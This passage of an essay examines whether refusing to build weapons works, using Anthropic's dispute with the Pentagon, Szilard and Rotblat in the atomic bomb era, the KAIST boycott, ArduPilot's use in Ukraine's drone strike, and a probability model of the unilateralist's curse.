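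Anthropic's refusal made a private negotiation public. Without it, few people outside the Pentagon would have known that "any lawful use" was becoming a standard term, or asked whether it covered autonomous weapons. OpenAI would have had less reason to publish its clause, and critics could not have pressed it to add another. The lawsuits also produced sworn statements about how the military receives, tests and updates AI models, which anyone drafting a law on military AI can use.

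The refusal also showed that the Pentagon valued Claude more than its public statements suggested. In April, during the lawsuits, news reports indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model unusually skilled at cybersecurity. White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together. Anthropic could keep its two limits and still get that meeting because it had something the government wanted and could not easily buy elsewhere. Most companies that supply parts and software for drones lack that advantage.

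## Scientists and engineers who refuse

Scientists and engineers who refuse to work on a weapon have seldom stopped it, but a few have kept useful knowledge from an enemy for a while. This worked best when only a few people had the knowledge and all agreed to keep it secret, as American physicists did in 1940. Far more people can now write software that steers a drone or recognises a truck, so an engineer who refuses is fairly easy to replace.

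An engineer who says "If I don't, someone else will" is often right, but that is a poor reason to do the work. A better reason for building a weapon is that an aggressor will have it anyway.

### Szilard's plan for secrecy

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to worry about nuclear explosives in 1933, before anyone knew how to make one. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable and disliked secrecy in science.

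In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If each split released more than one new neutron, the reaction could spread from atom to atom and might end in an explosion. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret. Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and replied, "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and said he would cable if they agreed on anything. When no cable came for weeks, Joliot's team assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and it published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

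The Columbia physicists had found the same thing by mid-March, as German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard again pressed Fermi for secrecy. Fermi still disliked the idea, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers.

On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists submit papers as usual, so that the submission date proved who was first, but that journals not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a team in Washington agreed to hold back, and Niels Bohr went along although he doubted it would work. The plan mainly needed Joliot's consent.

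### Why Joliot published

Joliot answered that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, and that he would publish. Weart gives several reasons. Joliot believed in open science and expected no atomic bomb for many years, if ever. He wanted to develop nuclear power and feared he would struggle to raise money if other teams published first. He also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded him. Finally, an American news release had wrongly reported that a team in Washington had already observed the neutrons that mattered.

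On 22 April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split, though the true figure is about 2.5. The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. One of them warned the British government, and three German scientists wrote to ministries in Berlin. Official research followed in both countries.

Joliot's fear that others would publish first was mistaken, at least for the moment. Only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment, and it had agreed to wait. He was probably right about the longer run, since physicists everywhere knew that uranium could be split. But a delay of even a few months would have been valuable in 1939.

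### The secrecy that worked

Szilard kept trying, and in February 1940 he held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. He also suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications they needed for their careers.

That spring Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but he complied when George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, also asked. German scientists later measured carbon wrongly, abandoned it and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is speculative, because nobody knows whether the Germans would have trusted the figure or built a bomb with it.

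In June 1940 two physicists in Berkeley published a paper describing the first step towards making plutonium, without noticing its connection to bombs. Other scientists protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist who had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, then persuaded journal editors to send papers on uranium to a committee before printing them. The committee held back the sensitive ones and expected to publish them later, with their original dates. Within weeks American physicists had set up a working system of censorship without the government imposing it.

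Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because France was collapsing and the danger was obvious. He also had an official position, and he needed the agreement of only a few editors. But the secrecy also alerted Soviet physicists, who noticed that well-known names had disappeared from American journals and guessed why.

These physicists refused to help Germany, but many of them went on to build a bomb themselves. Their method would be hard to repeat with autonomous weapons because no small group of editors controls the software for recognising vehicles, and much of it is already public.

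### Rotblat leaves the Manhattan Project

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the atomic bomb, because he feared a German one. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005), a blog post, quotes him explaining that the Allies needed a bomb only to threaten retaliation.

In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was shocked, since thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up their own bomb project. He writes in *Rotblat Account* that he then had no reason to stay, and he left on Christmas Eve.

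The intelligence chief at Los Alamos, the project's laboratory, had a file of accusations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily disproved them, but he still had to promise not to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues therefore could not be persuaded by his example, and the project tested a bomb less than seven months later.

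Rotblat later asked why others had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity. They wanted to find out whether the bomb would work before they debated its use. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

Waiting for the test was a problem because the scientists lost most of their influence once the bomb existed. Szilard, who had stayed in the project, organised a petition in July 1945 against dropping it on Japan before the Japanese had been offered clear terms of surrender, but the petition had no effect.

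Rotblat's departure had more influence after the war, when he could talk about it. He moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss how to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons.

### The boycott of KAIST

In February 2018 KAIST, South Korea's leading science university, opened a research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Jun (2018) reported that the two were "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, asked KAIST for assurances and received none. More than fifty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, then signed the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018). They pledged not to visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until Shin promised that the centre would develop no autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful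 human control".

Shin gave that promise almost immediately, and the researchers called off the boycott within days, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018). The threat worked because its target, a single university, depended on foreign colleagues. Discover's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project* describes how the researchers used their own expertise as a bargaining tool. They would not have the same leverage over a drone factory, which has no visiting professors.

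Discover's headline is overstated, though. KAIST promised not to use the centre for such weapons, but did not promise to close it. It also denied ever intending to build them, so it may have given up nothing. The Korea Times (2018) listed the centre's four main tasks as a command system, navigation for an uncrewed submarine, aviation training and object tracking. All four could continue under the promise, although an autonomous weapon could use the technology from at least three of them.

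KAIST has since taken on more military work. In 2023 Hanwha Aerospace opened a centre there for self-driving military vehicles that can navigate despite jamming, as Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology* reports. By July 2025 KAIST was running a centre for defence swarm systems and planning another, on autonomous systems, with the arms company LIG Nex1, according to Asia Business Daily. In February 2026 LIG Nex1 unveiled a swarm of attack drones. OECD's *LIG Nex1 Unveils AI-Powered Swarm Suicide Drones at DSK 2026* (2026) names a state defence agency, not KAIST, as the company's partner.

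None of this shows that KAIST broke its promise. The promise allows it to work on weapons that people control, and KAIST decides for itself what counts as meaningful control. The researchers who threatened the boycott have no right to inspect its laboratories.

### The 2018 pledge

In July 2018, AI researchers and companies signed the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*, promising to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons. The pledge covers more stages than the Geneva draft does. The Future of Life Institute (2018) counted more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals as signatories at the launch, including Google DeepMind, its co-founder Demis Hassabis, and Elon Musk.

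An engineer can cite the pledge when refusing an assignment. But nobody checks whether signatories keep it, and what counts as "support" is unclear. TRT World's *AI in warfare* lists Musk's SpaceX, which has merged with xAI, among the Pentagon's AI suppliers. Supplying a general-purpose model to an army doesn't prove that he has helped to build an autonomous weapon, though he could end up doing so without knowing it.

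Employees who object seem to have less influence now than in 2018, when Google gave up Project Maven. In April 2026, hundreds of Google workers asked the chief executive to keep the company's AI out of classified military work, as Common Dreams reports, but Google signed its classified deal anyway.

In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a researcher who resigned describes asking senior people in AI to take a stand on military uses. Nearly all declined. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed both the 2018 pledge and a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The researcher asked him to stop Google's own deal and doubts that he tried. Dean may have objected in private, so this is weak evidence about him, but it suggests that people find it easier to promise not to build a weapon themselves than to confront an employer whose customers might build one.

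### ArduPilot and the strike on Russian bombers

ArduPilot is free autopilot software, developed largely by volunteers, that keeps a drone stable and flies it along a planned route. In its code of conduct, ArduPilot (2018) prohibits its developers from knowingly helping to turn vehicles that run the software into weapons. Maintainers can reject a contributor's code or ban the contributor.

These rules bind the developers but not the users. ArduPilot's *License (GPLv3)* lets anyone copy and modify the program. The developers could not ban military use and still call the program open source. Free Software Magazine's *Can the Terms of the GPL Prevent GNU/Linux being used for War?* explains that the standard definition of open source rules out limits on the field in which people use a program.

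On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked four Russian air bases with 117 small drones, which its agents had smuggled into Russia and hidden in trucks. One base was more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* reports that the drones ran ArduPilot. Pilots steered them over Russian mobile phone networks, and ArduPilot kept each drone steady during the delay between a command and the response. The drones may also have had software to help them hit weak points on the aircraft, but they were not fully autonomous. Ukraine claimed to have hit more than 40 aircraft. American officials thought it had hit about 20 and destroyed 10 of those, according to Machine's *Open source drone warfare and vibe coding on the battlefield* (2025).

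404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* quotes Chris Anderson, who had launched ArduPilot from his basement 18 years earlier, as writing "Crazy." In a forum thread, *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a member of the development team concedes that people use ArduPilot as a weapon in numerous conflicts and says the team can do little except refuse to support or advertise such uses. Another participant points out that dropping a bag of flour on a target takes the same calculation as dropping a bomb.

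The developers' refusal means that an army must write and test its own military additions. That probably took Ukraine little effort, because the software already solved the hard problem of stable flight. The developers could have withheld the software only before releasing it, when it was a hobby project and nobody had much reason to. Many people would also think this use was justified, because the bombers had been launching missiles at Ukrainian cities.

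### The chance that somebody builds it

Suppose *N* governments or companies could each build a machine community, and each does so with probability *p*, independently of the others. Refusal works only if all of them refuse, as with the Pentagon's suppliers, and the chance of that is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one builds a machine community is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| Capable actors | Chance that each builds | Chance that at least one builds |
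|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 64% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 40% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 19 | 5% | 62% |

Even if each of twenty actors is 95% likely to refrain, someone will probably build. Halving every actor's willingness (*p*) lowers the chance that anyone builds to 40%, and cutting the number of capable actors (*N*) to five lowers it to 23%. Norms and treaties are mostly meant to lower *p*, while export controls are meant to lower *N*. If one actor is certain to refuse and nobody else changes course, the chance falls by only two percentage points, as the last row shows.

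The assumption of independence is optimistic, because one actor's decision to build gives its rivals a reason to build too. With *p* at 5%, about one of the other nineteen would build on average. If fear of the first builder raised *p* to 30%, the average would be nearly six. Even rumours of a programme could raise *p* before anyone had built anything.

Actors can also influence one another towards restraint. The number of capable actors matters much less when their decisions are linked. If all twenty followed the same norm so closely that they either all built or all refrained, still with a 5% chance of building, the chance that anyone built would be only 5%.

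### The unilateralist's curse

The formula does not depend on why an actor builds. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies the same mathematics to a narrower problem, in which several people can each start a project alone but want to do so only if it would benefit everyone. Their estimates of its value contain random errors. The project goes ahead if even one person overestimates it badly enough, so the most optimistic person decides for the whole group.

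Suppose the project's true value is −1, and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action. One person working alone would still wrongly judge the project worthwhile about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% with four people and 58% with five.

The three philosophers propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone, and suggest several ways of doing it:

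- They can share their evidence and reasoning, although this may be impossible if the information is itself dangerous.
- They can each assume that they are the most optimistic member of the group and demand a better case before acting. In one version of the model, two people should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four people only if it exceeds 1.
- They can keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a law, an institution or a majority vote. If they cannot hold a vote, they can ask themselves how it would go.

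Szilard's plan combined the first and third of these remedies, and Fermi accepted the third when he agreed to follow the majority. American microbiologists also used the third in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety rules.

Joliot only partly fits the unilateralist's curse. He was more hopeful about nuclear power and less worried about bombs than Szilard was, but he also wanted credit and funding, so he was not simply mistaken about the common good. Bostrom and colleagues offer Rotblat as another possible example. He noticed in 1939 that a chain reaction might be possible and told nobody until war broke out. They write that he then "unilaterally triggered" Britain's bomb project by confiding in colleagues. This overstates his role, because by Weart's account the physicist George Thomson had already warned the British government in the spring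 of 1939, after Joliot's paper.

Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that existing institutions often limit the problem. For example, a researcher can safely promote a doubtful drug because years of testing will follow. He makes exceptions for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and autonomous weapons fit at least the last two.

The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that conformity would have stopped people such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their principle of conformity. The essay accepts, however, that weapons technology calls for caution, and says that well-meaning individuals play at most a minor part in developing it. That seems right, since a government that builds drones to win a war has usually not misjudged the common good, and asking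 it to consider how other governments would vote is unlikely to help.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to people who can block a project alone, as any state can under the consensus rule in Geneva. But it gives an ordinary engineer little reason to help build a weapon she objects to, because the project will continue without her. Her colleagues' agreement is also weak evidence that she is wrong. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act may leave out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the project was wrong. A drone company's staff will similarly include few people who object to drones.

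### "If I don't, someone else will"

An engineer who uses this argument predicts that a replacement would do the work about as soon and as well. She concludes that refusing would change nothing, so she may as well take the job. The prediction is sometimes false, as it was for Joliot. It can also be self-fulfilling. Twenty engineers who would all prefer to refuse may each take the job because they expect the others to.

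Even if someone else would build the weapon, a scientist's refusal may delay it. A reader of the essay on unilateral action says that without the inventor of the machine gun, someone else would have invented it "just slightly later". A short delay may be enough to finish a treaty or prepare a defence, but it is less attractive if it affects only one side in a war.

An engineer's refusal delays a project longer when the engineer's skills are scarce. Many people can retrain a program to recognise tanks, but probably far fewer can make a hundred drones cooperate under jamming, so a refusal by one of the latter is likely to cause a longer delay. Rotblat had rare skills, but by the end of 1944 the Manhattan Project had enough physicists to continue without him.

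A public refusal can also change what others do. Suppose one of the twenty actors in the table refuses, and its example lowers each other actor's chance of building from 5% to 4%. The chance that at least one actor builds then falls from 64% to 54%, compared with 62% after a silent refusal. Security officials can prevent this effect by imposing silence on those who refuse, as they did with Rotblat.

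The last reply is that people are responsible for what they do themselves, whatever others would have done. A guard who beats a prisoner can't excuse himself by saying that the next guard would have done it. Rotblat seems to have felt something similar about his research, since he wrote that he "wanted to decide myself how my work should be applied". People who judge actions only by their results will answer that refusing does nothing for the victims, who may be worse off if whoever replaces the engineer is less careful. A conscientious engineer who stayed might, for instance, insist on a recall signal. That is a good reason to stay if she has enough influence to get one and is prepared to leave if her managers refuse.

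### When an aggressor will not refuse

Refusing can be wrong. If engineers in a country under attack decline to build weapons that the enemy already uses, other people may die as a result. A Ukrainian programmer who refused to write lock-on software would leave pilots with drones that fail under jamming, while Russia kept its own lock-on software. Nixon could renounce germ weapons because the United States still had nuclear ones, but Ukraine has no such alternative.

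Rotblat accepted this argument when he joined the Manhattan Project. He had early doubts but "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut", as *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him. Forty years later he still would not promise to act differently in a similar situation, "not being an absolute pacifist".

Bogosian, in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, opposes campaigning against autonomous weapons at all. He argues that arms control seems to work only when weapons are not vital to national security, so a campaign is unlikely to succeed if states really need autonomous weapons. The experience with blinding lasers and landmines partly supports him. Bogosian, who served in a field artillery unit, also says that soldiers already kill by following procedures, with no single person weighing the morality of each death. If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, he thinks the blame should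 fall on the engineer or programmer who got the procedures wrong. But if engineers must take that blame, they have a stronger claim to refuse work they consider unsafe.

Defending against an aggressor justifies building only what the defence needs. That may include lock-on, where a person still chooses the target, but not a drone that searches a town for people. Under heavy jamming, requiring a person to choose the target will make some attacks fail, and an engineer whose city is being bombed may reasonably drop that requirement for drones that hunt artillery in empty fields. Leaving out a timer or a geographic boundary is much harder to defend, since neither needs a radio link.

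The threat may also be smaller than it looks, or disappear. The Germans had abandoned their bomb well before Rotblat learned that they had, and Groves already had another enemy in mind. An engineer who joins a weapons project because of a particular enemy could decide at the start what would make her leave, before curiosity and her career become reasons to stay.
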